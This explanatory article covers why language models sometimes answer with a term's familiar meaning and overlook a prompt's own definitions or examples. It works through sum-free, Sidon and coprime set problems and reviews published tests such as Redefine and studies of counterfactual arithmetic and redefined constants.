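# Why language models ignore a prompt's own definitions and examples in questions about sets and numbers

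## What models bring from training and what the prompt supplies

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers depend on its training, which sets the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the program behaves, and on the prompt, which is the text a user or an application gives it. Training and the prompt usually favor the same answer. They favor different answers when a prompt gives a familiar word an unfamiliar definition, or shows an example that doesn't fit the familiar meaning. Models then sometimes answer as though the definition or the example were absent. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies such failures as "strong prior".

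### How training creates expectations

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes training as starting from a network with random parameters. Developers then feed the network an enormous amount of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing the loss, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. Assigning a low probability to a common continuation therefore adds a lot to the total loss, so over billions or trillions of examples the network comes to put most of its probability on whatever usually follows. This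 stage, called pretraining, produces a base model.

A language model will most likely continue "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) uses both examples to argue that the underlying task is the same each time, namely to predict which words are most likely to follow in the public body of human writing. At that level, the task does not distinguish a fact about the Moon from a line of a nursery rhyme.

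The same account applies to definitions. Textbooks and web pages repeat that a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself, so those words, and the answers that go with them (7 is prime, 9 is not), become likely wherever "prime" appears. Shanahan describes the network's task but leaves open how the network performs it, and it may well store the definition in a more useful form than a string of words. Either way, training has made this definition likely before anyone writes a prompt.

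A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question. *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on the later stages of training (Verma, 2026), gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may respond with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a milder example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, gives the name and the dates of the presidency and stops.

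That later training, or post-training, usually has three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, developers show the model instructions together with good responses. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that the objective is still next-token prediction. This training shifts the model's probabilities towards following instructions. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program checks each result, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely.

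Verma remarks that flattery doesn't work on a checking program, but that the program may still check the wrong thing. A similar problem probably arises with definitions. If the practice problems use "prime", "even" and "sum" in their ordinary senses, as most published problems do, a model can earn full reward without detecting whether a prompt has redefined a word.

This recipe is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model of September 2026, lists internet text, other datasets and synthetic data from other models, followed by post-training to turn the result into an assistant. It is less clear how much of the base model's expectations survive the later stages. Lambert's working view is that a light round of post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains, but that this is less true as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. By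 Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. Compute is a poor measure of influence, and reinforcement learning's share has grown since. Still, post-training adjusts the base model's existing expectations rather than starting from nothing.

Here, the prior means the expectations a model has from training, before it takes the prompt's definitions and examples into account.

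### How a model adapts to a prompt

A model's parameters (also known as weights) normally stay fixed while it answers, yet the same model can translate, sort or calculate depending on the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the term "in-context learning" for this ability to adapt to a task from the text of the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds demonstrations, each pairing an input with its correct output, and leaves the last output blank, as in "cheese → fromage, bread → pain, milk →". Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window. Lambert gives three to eight or more as the usual range in later evaluations.

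"Learning" may be too strong a word for some of this. Brown and colleagues say in a footnote that their terms leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, observes that practitioners often reserve the term for cases where the model seems to be learning something new. The distinction hardly matters for the French example, where the pairs only have to indicate a familiar task, but it matters a lot when the demonstrations contradict the familiar task. In "hot → froid, big → petit, open →", each French word is the opposite of the English one, so the next output should be "fermé" (closed). If a model uses demonstrations only to pick out a task it already knows, the nearest match is translation into French, and it will output "ouvert" (open). To output "fermé", the model has to work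 out the rule from the pairs.

Models can also write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. At first this took a special prompt. The demonstrations might include the steps as well as the result: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, which makes 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. Later the phrase "think step by step" was enough. Lambert notes that since late 2024 developers have offered reasoning models, which produce long working before every answer without such a prompt.

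The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a riddle to show the difference a reasoning trace can make. The riddle describes something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a trace answers "sugar cube" and reinterprets each clue to fit. A system with one considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues and settles on a coffee bean. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including the trace. A trace should therefore help if it restates the prompt's definition just before the answer, but not if it restates the usual definition.

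### Definitions, examples and conditions

Suppose a company gives a model its staff handbook and asks questions about pay. The handbook may define "weekend" as Friday and Saturday. A definition covers every case at once, and the model only has to apply it.

The prompt may instead contain examples. For example, Ana received the weekend rate for working a Friday, and Ben received the ordinary rate for working a Sunday. The model must infer the unstated rule, and some examples help more than others. An example in which Carla received the weekend rate for a Saturday fits both the usual meaning of "weekend" and the company's, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. One well-chosen example can likewise settle whether a set of numbers counts as sum-free, which means that no two of its elements, which may be the same element twice, add up to an element of the set.

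A prompt may also add a condition to the problem, such as that the company pays everyone the ordinary rate this month, whatever the day. This changes the facts that determine the answer, though the words keep their meanings. A model that reproduces the answer to the more familiar problem, without the condition, will get it wrong.

### When the prior and the prompt disagree

The standard meaning of a term is its usual definition, which will have appeared in the model's training data. The stated definition is the one in the prompt. The prior answer to a question is the correct one under the standard meaning, or for the familiar version of a problem. The prompt answer is the correct one under the definition, conditions and examples in the prompt.

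A model could be asked, for each day of the week, whether a shift earns the weekend rate under the handbook's definition. The prior answer is yes for Sunday and no for Friday, while the prompt answer is the reverse. The two answers are the same for the other five days. A model that ignored the handbook completely would therefore answer five of the seven questions correctly, a score of 71%, and its correct answer about Saturday would look exactly like that of a model that had applied the definition. Only the Friday and Sunday questions, both of which it would get wrong, show which definition the model used. An average over many such questions means little unless we know how many of them have different prior and prompt answers.

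Because the two informative questions have opposite correct answers, they also help reveal whether a model answers "no" by habit. Such a model would get the Sunday question right but the Friday question wrong.

### Override and other ways to be wrong

Override occurs when a model gives the answer favored by its training, even though the prompt determines a different answer and the model can interpret the prompt correctly. For example, suppose a prompt includes a handbook that defines the weekend as Friday and Saturday. The model may answer that a Sunday shift earns the weekend rate, yet correctly give the handbook's definition when asked for it.

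Other failures also produce wrong answers, so a study that counts every wrong answer as override will overstate the effect. The simplest is inability. Ana worked 17.5 hours at a weekend rate of €23.40, so the company owes €409.50. A model that picks the right days and the right rate but reports €419.50 has made an arithmetic error, which neither meaning of "weekend" explains. Inability can be less obvious in harder mathematics, because a model that cannot work through an unfamiliar definition may fall back on a verdict it has seen before, which will often be the prior answer.

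A misreading can also look like override. Suppose a prompt counts Friday as part of the weekend, its rota has Maria on Friday and Marta on Thursday, and the question is whether Maria earns the weekend rate. A model that reads Marta's line by mistake will answer no. The usual meaning of "weekend" gives the same answer because it excludes Friday, but it played no part in the mistake. A follow-up question about which day Maria worked would reveal the misreading, which the answer alone would not show.

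Some prompts are ambiguous. On a Wednesday, "next Friday" may mean the day after tomorrow or the Friday after that, and both readings are ordinary English. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person might not know what to include. An ambiguous prompt has no single prompt answer for the model to override. It is then sensible for the model to use the most common reading, even if the user turns out to have meant something else.

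These cases include definitions that exist but are missing from the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names in an exhibit, while a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only the reporting clause cannot know that a similar name outside the exhibit does not count. Wu and Xiao therefore treat noticing that a definition is missing as a separate ability from following one, which is the ability that override concerns.

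The prior can also have a weaker effect, changing a model's probabilities without changing its answer. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, considers prompts that define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". A model may follow the definition and answer "forest", but still assign "hospital", which fits the ordinary meaning of "doctor", more probability than it would have if the prompt had redefined a neutral word. This is evidence that the prior influences the model, but it is not override because the model still gave the prompt answer.

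### Familiar words in local senses

This matters because people constantly redefine words in technical work, not only in puzzles. Contracts define their capitalised terms, and software manuals give words like "pool" and "position" narrow meanings. Wu and Xiao note that in many gaming communities a "tank" is a player who absorbs hits to protect the group. Mathematicians disagree on whether 0 is a natural number, so careful writers state their convention at the outset.

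Documents about AI also define the same term in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for risks that come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. As a footnote points out, the EU's AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The report therefore lists labour-market effects under systemic risks and cyberattacks under malicious use, though a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could well be a systemic risk under the Act's definition. If someone asks a model to list the report's systemic risks and it uses the Act's definition, the list will be fluent and plausible, and every item might be correct for another document. Someone who asked because they had not read the report will find this error hard to catch.

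As Wang points out, a model should use a word's defined meaning where the definition applies and its usual meaning everywhere else, so making the model forget the usual meaning wouldn't help. For example, a lawyer's assistant that reads "Term" as the contract defines it still has to understand "term" in the covering letter.

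## What a counterexample settles in a question about sets of numbers

Sets of numbers make good test cases because a single word can change a definition, and a program can work out the answer with or without that word. The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), contests for secondary-school students in the United States, used one such question twice in 2025, as Problem 21 of the AMC 10A and Problem 15 of the AMC 12A.

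### The sum-free question

*2025 AMC 12A Problem 15*, published by the teaching site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, reproduces the full contest question. A set is sum-free if x + y is never in the set when x and y are "not necessarily distinct" elements of it. For example, {1, 4, 6} and the empty set are sum-free, but {2, 4, 5} is not. Contestants had to find the largest possible size of a sum-free subset of {1, 2, 3, ..., 20}, choosing from 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12.

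The words in parentheses mean that a set containing both a number and its double is not sum-free. Mathematicians also study a looser version, in which x and y have to be different. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues, 2026) calls sets that meet this looser version "weakly sum-free" and gives {1, 2, 4, 8} as an example. No two different elements of this set add up to another element, so it is weakly sum-free, but it is not sum-free because 1 + 1 = 2.

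| Set | Sums that are also in the set | Sum-free? | Weakly sum-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | none | yes | yes |
| {1, 4, 6} | none | yes | yes |
| {2, 4, 5} | 2 + 2 = 4 | no | yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3 | no | no |

Suppose someone skips the parentheses and assumes that x and y are different. The sums to check in {2, 4, 5} are then 2 + 4 = 6, 2 + 5 = 7 and 4 + 5 = 9. None is in the set, so this reader would expect {2, 4, 5} to be labeled sum-free. The question lists it as not sum-free, which is a reason to reread the definition. {2, 4, 5} is the only discriminating example in the question, because the empty set and {1, 4, 6} have the same label under both definitions. Not every set that fails would expose the mistake. If the contest had used {1, 2, 3} instead, the careless reader would have found 1 + 2 = 3 and noticed nothing wrong.

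An example distinguishes between some definitions but not others. If a prompt contained the three examples and no definition, they would also fit the rule that no element may be twice another. Under that rule, the largest subset of {1, ..., 20} has 14 elements: the ten odd numbers plus 4, 12, 16 and 20. Listing {1, 4, 5} as not sum-free would exclude this rule, because no element of that set is twice another but 1 + 4 = 5. So {2, 4, 5} is enough in the contest question only because the rest of the definition has already narrowed the choice to two readings.

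### Why the answers are 10 and 11

Let S be a sum-free subset of {1, ..., 20} with largest element m. The proof in *2025 AMC 10A Problem 21* (LIVE by Po-Shen Loh) pairs each number i below m with m − i. The two numbers in a pair add up to m, which is in S, so S can contain at most one of them.

If m is odd, this pairs off all the numbers below m, and there are (m − 1)/2 pairs. With m included, S has at most (m + 1)/2 elements. If m is even, there are m/2 − 1 pairs, and m/2 has no partner. It can't be in S, because m/2 + m/2 = m, so S has at most m/2 elements. Since m is at most 20, both cases give a maximum of 10. The set {11, ..., 20} reaches this maximum, since its smallest sum is 22, and so does the set of ten odd numbers, since the sum of two odd numbers is even.

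For weakly sum-free sets, only the step about m/2 changes. Adding m/2 to itself no longer counts, so m/2 may be in the set, and the maximum for even m rises to m/2 + 1. For m = 20 the maximum is 11, reached by the set {10, ..., 20}, where the smallest sum of two different elements is 10 + 11 = 21.

The only weakly sum-free subset with 11 elements is {10, ..., 20}. Such a subset must contain 10, 20 and exactly one number from each pair that adds up to 20. Suppose it also contained some i below 10. Then i + 10 would be out, so its partner 10 − i would be in. But i and 10 − i add up to 10, which is a contradiction unless i = 5. In that case 5 is the only number below 10 in the set, so 11 and 16 are both in, and 5 + 11 = 16. Anyone who answers 11 and then has to produce a set can therefore give only {10, ..., 20}, which the contest's definition excludes because 10 + 10 = 20.

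The same argument works for {1, ..., n}. The largest sum-free subset has n/2 elements, rounded up, and the largest weakly sum-free subset has n/2, rounded down, plus 1. The second number is larger by one when n is even, and both are (n + 1)/2 when n is odd.

An earlier contest had the same question with an odd n. In Art of Problem Solving's *2022 AMC 10B Problems/Problem 14*, the set is {1, ..., 25}, and "not necessarily distinct" is again in parentheses. The answer is 13 with or without those words, so a correct answer is no evidence that a model took them into account.

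### Reversing the question

In the 2025 question, the stated definition is also the standard meaning of "sum-free", so 10 is both the prior answer and the prompt answer. A model that answered 11 would be wrong, but not because it followed the standard meaning. It might have assumed that "two elements" means two different elements, as people usually do in ordinary speech, or it might have missed the parentheses.

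We can reverse the question so that the standard meaning conflicts with the prompt. The new prompt defines a set as sum-free if x + y is never in the set for any two different elements x and y, and it lists both {1, 4, 6} and {2, 4, 5} as sum-free. The prompt answer is now 11, while the prior answer is still 10. The set {2, 4, 5} is now a counterexample to the standard meaning. Its label has to change with the definition, because a prompt that kept the old label would contradict itself and have no single prompt answer.

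The reversed definition is unusual but legitimate. Entry *A085489* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) counts the subsets of {1, ..., n} in which no two different elements add up to an element of the subset, and describes them as "one version of 'sum-free subsets'". It also notes that MathWorld, a reference site, defines the term differently.

Sometimes a definition is ambiguous and only an example settles its meaning. In Maastricht University's *MMM Competition 2025* (2025), a set is sum-free if no two elements "add up to a third element", which most people would probably take to mean three different numbers. The problem then gives {1, 2} as a set that is not sum-free because 1 + 1 = 2, which shows that an element can be added to itself.

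Part of the Maastricht problem is to count the sum-free subsets of {1, ..., 6}. There are 24 if the definition allows an element to be added to itself, and 37 if it does not. The two definitions give different counts for {1, ..., n} whenever n is at least 2, because they always disagree on the subset {1, 2}.

The gap can also be large in questions about dividing numbers into groups. Suppose we want to split {1, ..., N} into two sum-free groups, with N as large as possible. 1 and 2 must go into different groups because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must go with 1 because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 can't go in that group, because 1 + 3 = 4, so it goes with 2. But 5 fits in neither group, because 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5. The maximum is therefore 4. If the groups only have to be weakly sum-free, which rules out only sums of two different numbers, the maximum doubles to 8. Vicenzi and colleagues give the split {1,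 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}.

### Sidon sets and coprime sets

A Sidon set is a set of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. This description leaves open whether a number may be paired with itself. In *Largest Sidon subsets in weak Sidon sets*, Ma and Tang (2026) use "Sidon" for the version that allows it and "weak Sidon" for the version that doesn't. The set {1, 2, 3} is weak Sidon, because its sums of two different elements are 3, 4 and 5, but it is not Sidon, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2.

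The largest subset of {1, ..., 5} whose pairwise sums are all different has three elements if we include each number added to itself, and four if we don't. With the doubled numbers included, four elements have ten sums. These all lie between 2 and 10, so they can take only nine values and two of them must be equal. A Sidon subset therefore has at most three elements, as {1, 2, 4} does. Without the doubled numbers, {1, 2, 3, 5} works because its sums are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. All five numbers together don't work, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3.

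Ma and Tang also prove that a weak Sidon set fails to be a Sidon set exactly when it contains three equally spaced numbers, such as 1, 2 and 3. An example that distinguishes the two definitions must therefore contain such a triple. The set {1, 2, 4} has none and is a Sidon set under either definition, so including it in a prompt would not show which definition is meant. They also show that some weak Sidon sets of n numbers have no Sidon subset larger than (n + 1)/2, rounded up, so switching to the stricter definition can mean discarding almost half of a large set.

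The word "coprime" is ambiguous for sets of more than two numbers. Two whole numbers are coprime if no number greater than 1 divides both. For a larger set, the condition may be that no number greater than 1 divides all the members, or that none divides any two of them. The set {6, 10, 15} meets only the first condition, because 6 and 10 share the factor 2, 6 and 15 share 3, and 10 and 15 share 5. A prompt that lists this set as coprime therefore rules out the second condition. It also rules out the reading that one coprime pair is enough, because the set has no such pair. Listing {2, 3, 4} as coprime would rule out the second condition but not the one-pair reading, since 2 and 3 are coprime.

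The two conditions can give very different answers. The largest subset of {2, ..., 10} with no overall common factor is the whole set, with nine elements. If every pair must be coprime, each element needs a prime factor that no other element has. Only 2, 3, 5 and 7 are available, so the maximum is four. It is less obvious here which answer a model would give by default. Mathematicians usually say "pairwise coprime" for the stricter condition, so "coprime" alone suggests nine. But "coprime" most often describes two numbers, and a model might well apply it to every pair. An experimenter would have to ask the question without a definition to find out.

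### Why these questions invite the error

In all these cases, a small change in wording changes the definition, and the rest of the prompt can stay the same, so most of the text still resembles the familiar question. Looser wordings elsewhere add to the confusion. Quanta Magazine (2025), for instance, describes sum-free sets as sets in which "no two numbers in the set will add to a third". Specialists can be casual about the term too. Vicenzi and colleagues distinguish the two definitions carefully in their text, but their function that checks for weakly sum-free sets is named "sum_free_addition".

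The terms are also associated with well-known results. Random Math, another site with solutions to contest problems, calls the sum-free subset problem very famous in combinatorics. Quanta's article covered Benjamin Bedert's February 2025 solution to a question Paul Erdős asked in 1965 about sum-free subsets of arbitrary sets of integers. A model's training data probably includes many discussions that use "sum-free" in its standard sense, along with standard examples such as the odd numbers or the upper half of {1, ..., n}. It may also include the answer to the AMC question. None of this shows how far one example in a prompt can counteract the effect of that training.

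Finally, a wrong answer looks plausible. Both 10 and 11 are about half of 20 and were among the contest's choices, and their short proofs differ in one step. If a model answers 10 to the reversed question, its argument can be a valid proof under the standard definition. A person who checks the reasoning but not the definition will probably accept it.

### Published cases

The reversed AMC question and the Sidon and coprime questions were made up as illustrations. They don't show that any model fails, and there appears to be no published test of models on them. There also appears to be no documented case of a model requiring the elements to be different and therefore answering 11 to the original AMC question.

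*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes more generally that models often misinterpret problem statements. The researchers who prepared its olympiad problems for testing models made the wording more specific and avoided yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess. But this doesn't show whether the misreadings came from models relying on familiar definitions.

The closest published case is a problem about a made-up term in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (Boye and Moëll, 2025), which tested eight models on 50 word problems. The problem defines a set of positive integers as "progressive" if at least three of its members belong to an arithmetic progression (a sequence with equal steps) whose step is larger than 1. Its example is a set containing 2, 6 and 42, which all belong to 2, 4, 6, ..., 42. The task is to construct a set of at least five numbers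 that is not progressive, or to explain why none exists.

No set of five whole numbers is a counterexample. Any three even numbers belong to a progression with step 2, and so do any three odd numbers, so a set that is not progressive has at most two even and two odd numbers. According to Boye and Moëll, only OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini reached this conclusion. The other models offered sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 16}, on the grounds that the differences between consecutive elements were not equal.

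That would be a good answer to the more familiar question of whether a set contains three equally spaced numbers, since no three powers of 2 are equally spaced. The prompt's example, {2, 6, 42}, rules this reading out, because the set is progressive even though its gaps, 4 and 36, are unequal. The prompt also explains why the set qualifies. Boye and Moëll write that they "can only assume" that pretraining led the models to their answer and made them ignore the example.

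This may well be override, but the evidence is thin. Boye and Moëll gave each model each problem only once. They didn't try the problem without the example or ask the models whether {2, 6, 42} was progressive, so some models may not have understood the definition. The models date from early 2025 or before and are far behind current ones. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 also failed, so working at length before answering wasn't enough to prevent the error even then.

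Another of their problems is closer to the issue of distinct elements. Two sets have no members in common, A with n members and B with n + 1. The task is to build a sequence of 2n + 1 numbers that alternates between the sets and starts and ends with a number from A. The sequence needs n + 1 numbers from A, so at least one member of A must appear twice. The problem doesn't forbid repeats, so if A = {1} and B = {2, 3}, the sequence 1, 2, 1 is a valid answer. All but two of the models failed because they treated each element as usable only once.

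Boye and Moëll suspect that the models had seen a similar problem in which it was essential that values not repeat. Most of the models had no trouble reusing a value when the question was about the chances of winning in three lotteries and there were only two possible values. But the original prompt didn't say that values could repeat or give an example, such as the sequence 1, 2, 1. So although the models added a condition of their own, they weren't ignoring a counterexample.

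## Tests that give a familiar term or symbol a new definition

Since 2022, researchers have run simpler tests of the same kind as the reversed sum-free question. The prompt gives a common word or symbol a new meaning and then asks a question that depends on that meaning. Models from 2022 often answered with the usual meaning instead, larger models more often than smaller ones. The best models of late 2026 almost never make this mistake on the simplest of these tests.

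### The Redefine task

The best-known of these tests, Redefine, was one of 11 winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Xudong Shen submitted the test, which has 1,244 items. A typical item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. The answer is 4 under the prompt's definition and 3 under the usual one.

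The contest compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two options and counted the more likely one as its answer. The wrong option is always the one that fits the usual meaning, so a model that merely guesses will choose it about half the time. Only an average score clearly below 50% is therefore firm evidence that models are biased towards the usual meaning.

Contractors answered a random sample of at least 50 items and agreed with Shen's labels every time. The organisers wanted this check because wrong labels can easily make larger models appear to perform worse. For example, if the labels on a set of simple true-or-false questions were switched, accuracy would almost certainly fall as model size increased. The agreement also makes it unlikely that many of the items are ambiguous.

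The contest tested several series of models, including GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, most of which had only been pretrained. Their training compute ranged over five orders of magnitude. The curves for Redefine are noisy, but in every series the largest model scored below the smallest. The smallest model scored above 50% in every series, and the largest scored 50% or lower in more than half of them.

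Under McKenzie and colleagues' "strong prior" explanation, larger models seem to rely more on their weights and less on the prompt. Memo Trap, another winner in this category, asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". GPT-4 scored below chance on that task and below every GPT-3 model.

There may be a second reason for the trend on Redefine. The new value, 462, appears in the prompt just before the question, so a weak model that tends to repeat recent text could favor 4. It would then score above 50% without using the redefinition, and part of the decline would come from larger models losing this tendency. The accuracy figures can't separate the two explanations.

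Models also had trouble with redefinitions in computer code. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) used Python programs that begin by swapping two built-in functions, such as "len", which measures length, and "print", which displays a result. After the swap, displaying the length of x requires "len(print(x))". Large models favored "print(len(x))", which programmers nearly always write but which is wrong here. Both names appear in the line that swaps them, so repeating recent text doesn't favor the right answer, which makes this test cleaner in that respect.

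### Larger models and a single demonstration

The contest's data were public before its paper appeared, and Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) soon ran all 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose again on six tasks, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling, and rose throughout on one. On the other four, including Redefine, larger models still did worse.

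Adding one demonstration to the prompt changed this. The table gives PaLM's accuracy on Redefine, in percent, by number of parameters.

| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefinition only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| With one randomly chosen demonstration | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| With the same demonstration every time | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
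| With the same demonstration and its working | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

The 44.1% is too far below 50% to be bad luck on 1,244 items, so the largest model really did lean towards the usual meaning. A single randomly chosen demonstration raised its score by 25 points, and the decline with size disappeared. The same treatment made the curves U-shaped or flat on all four of the tasks that had still been getting worse. (An earlier version of the paper had Redefine as an exception, because of an error in the contest's first release of the data.)

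Demonstrations were a less reliable remedy than this suggests. When Wei and colleagues used the same demonstration for every item, performance on a task about breaking a repetitive pattern again fell as models got larger. On Redefine, where the trend with a demonstration was flat, models with 1 billion and 540 billion parameters both missed roughly a third of the items.

The largest model scored about six points higher when it wrote out its working. The smallest model's score fell to 47.8%, but in this condition models had to produce text in a set format, which alone may be hard for a very small model.

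Wei and colleagues speculate that the U-shaped curves arise because each task contains an easier "distractor" task, which for Redefine is to answer with the common definition. Small models can do neither task. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, which gives the wrong answer, and large models learn to ignore it. This would mean that PaLM was still too small for Redefine. Later results fit this explanation, but developers also trained later models differently, so size may not explain the improvement.

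### Changed rules and a check that the model understood them

A wrong answer on Redefine doesn't show whether the model understood the new definition. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), a different team from Wu and Xiao, addressed this problem in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They took 11 tasks that models did well on and changed one background condition in each, keeping the general solution method the same.

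In their notation, f is the task, x is the input, w is the set of conditions, and f_w(x) is the correct output. The experiment changes w and keeps f the same. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10. This prior answer isn't a valid number in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. Seven plus two is nine, which base 9 writes as 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so the sum is 100.

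Before interpreting a wrong sum, Wu and colleagues checked whether the model had understood the base. They asked it for the number that follows a given one, which is a much easier question but still depends on the base. The number after 8 is 10 in base 9 and 9 in base 10. They formally require the easy question to have different correct answers under the old and new conditions. The same property makes {2, 4, 5} a discriminating example for sum-free sets.

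Another task used the card game SET. Each card has a color, a shape, a shading and a number of symbols, each with three possible values. Three cards form a valid set if, for each property, their values are all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues reversed the rule for number only, so that exactly two of the three cards had to match. Under the changed rule, cards with 2, 2 and 3 symbols can form a set, but cards with 1, 2 and 3 cannot. The model was given two cards and had to find the third. No card can be right under both rules, so the prior answer and the prompt answer always differ. In the comprehension check, the model had to say whether a given set was valid under each rule.

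A programming task changed what a number in square brackets means. Python counts positions from 0, so x[1] is the second item in x. The prompt described a language identical to Python except that it counts from 1, so x[1] is the first item. Sorting "ab" and "ba" by x[1] puts "ba" first in Python and "ab" first in the new language.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all from 2023 or earlier. They consistently did much worse on the changed versions, whether or not the prompt told them to think step by step. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks. For example, it could often say what came after 8 in base 9 and still get the addition wrong. Misunderstanding the new rule is therefore not a good explanation for GPT-4's errors.

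Accuracy alone isn't quite evidence of override, because it doesn't show which wrong answer a model gave. A model that writes 89 has ignored the base, while one that writes 101 has probably made a carrying error. The changed task may also be harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer.

Comparing the bases makes difficulty a less likely explanation. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but programmers use 8 and 16, so far more has been written about those two. Someone who had learned the general method would probably not find base 9 much harder than base 8, so the models seem to have learned something more specific to the bases in their training data.

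Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked additions in the relevant base. These demonstrations narrowed the accuracy gap with base 10, but it stayed large for bases 9, 11 and 16, and the gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example. In bases 11 and 16, a single demonstration lowered accuracy compared with none. Wu and colleagues suspect this is related to the letters those bases use as extra digits.

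### Redefined constants and units

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind Redefine to 19 newer models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Claude models. They redefined units of measurement and 15 constants, such as π, the speed of light and zero. A new value could be close to the real one (π as 4.5), far from it (500) or absurd (−10). In other prompts, they gave one constant the value of another, for example setting π to Planck's constant, a tiny number from quantum physics.

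The questions had three levels of difficulty. The easiest mostly asked for a first digit, the next for a short calculation such as π multiplied by 3, and the hardest for several steps, such as working out the Earth's surface area. Stringli and colleagues also asked every question without the redefinition. They call an answer "anchored" if it is correct under the usual definition but wrong under the new one, so anchored answers are prior answers in the sense used here.

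The paper's main finding is that larger models anchor more. The clearest support comes from the hardest questions with the most extreme swaps. The table converts the paper's percentages to counts out of 15, with one question for each constant.

| Model | Correct with no redefinition | Anchored, free answer | Anchored, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 5 | 11 |
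| Llama 405B | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 11 | 10 |

Ability explains part of this pattern. A model can give the usual answer to a hard physics question only if it can work that answer out, and the smallest models often couldn't. But ability doesn't explain the difference between the two larger Llama models, which did about equally well on the original questions.

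Whether larger models anchor more also depends on the level of the questions. On the short calculations, with the same swaps and free answers, the three Llama models anchored on 4, 2 and 1 of the 15 questions, and the largest anchored least. With only 15 questions per condition, though, a difference of one or two means little.

A more basic problem with the hardest questions is that redefining a symbol doesn't change the facts they ask about. If a prompt redefines π as −10 and asks for the Earth's surface area, Stringli and colleagues expect the model to put −10 into the formula, which gives about −1.6 billion square kilometers. But the Earth is still the same size, so 510 million square kilometers is a defensible reply. Likewise, a new value for Avogadro's number doesn't change how many molecules are in 54 grams of water. The problem doesn't arise with "What is π multiplied by 3?" Large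 models looked worst on the questions where the answer based on the prompt's definition is most open to dispute, so some of the anchoring may be a reasonable reading of an odd request.

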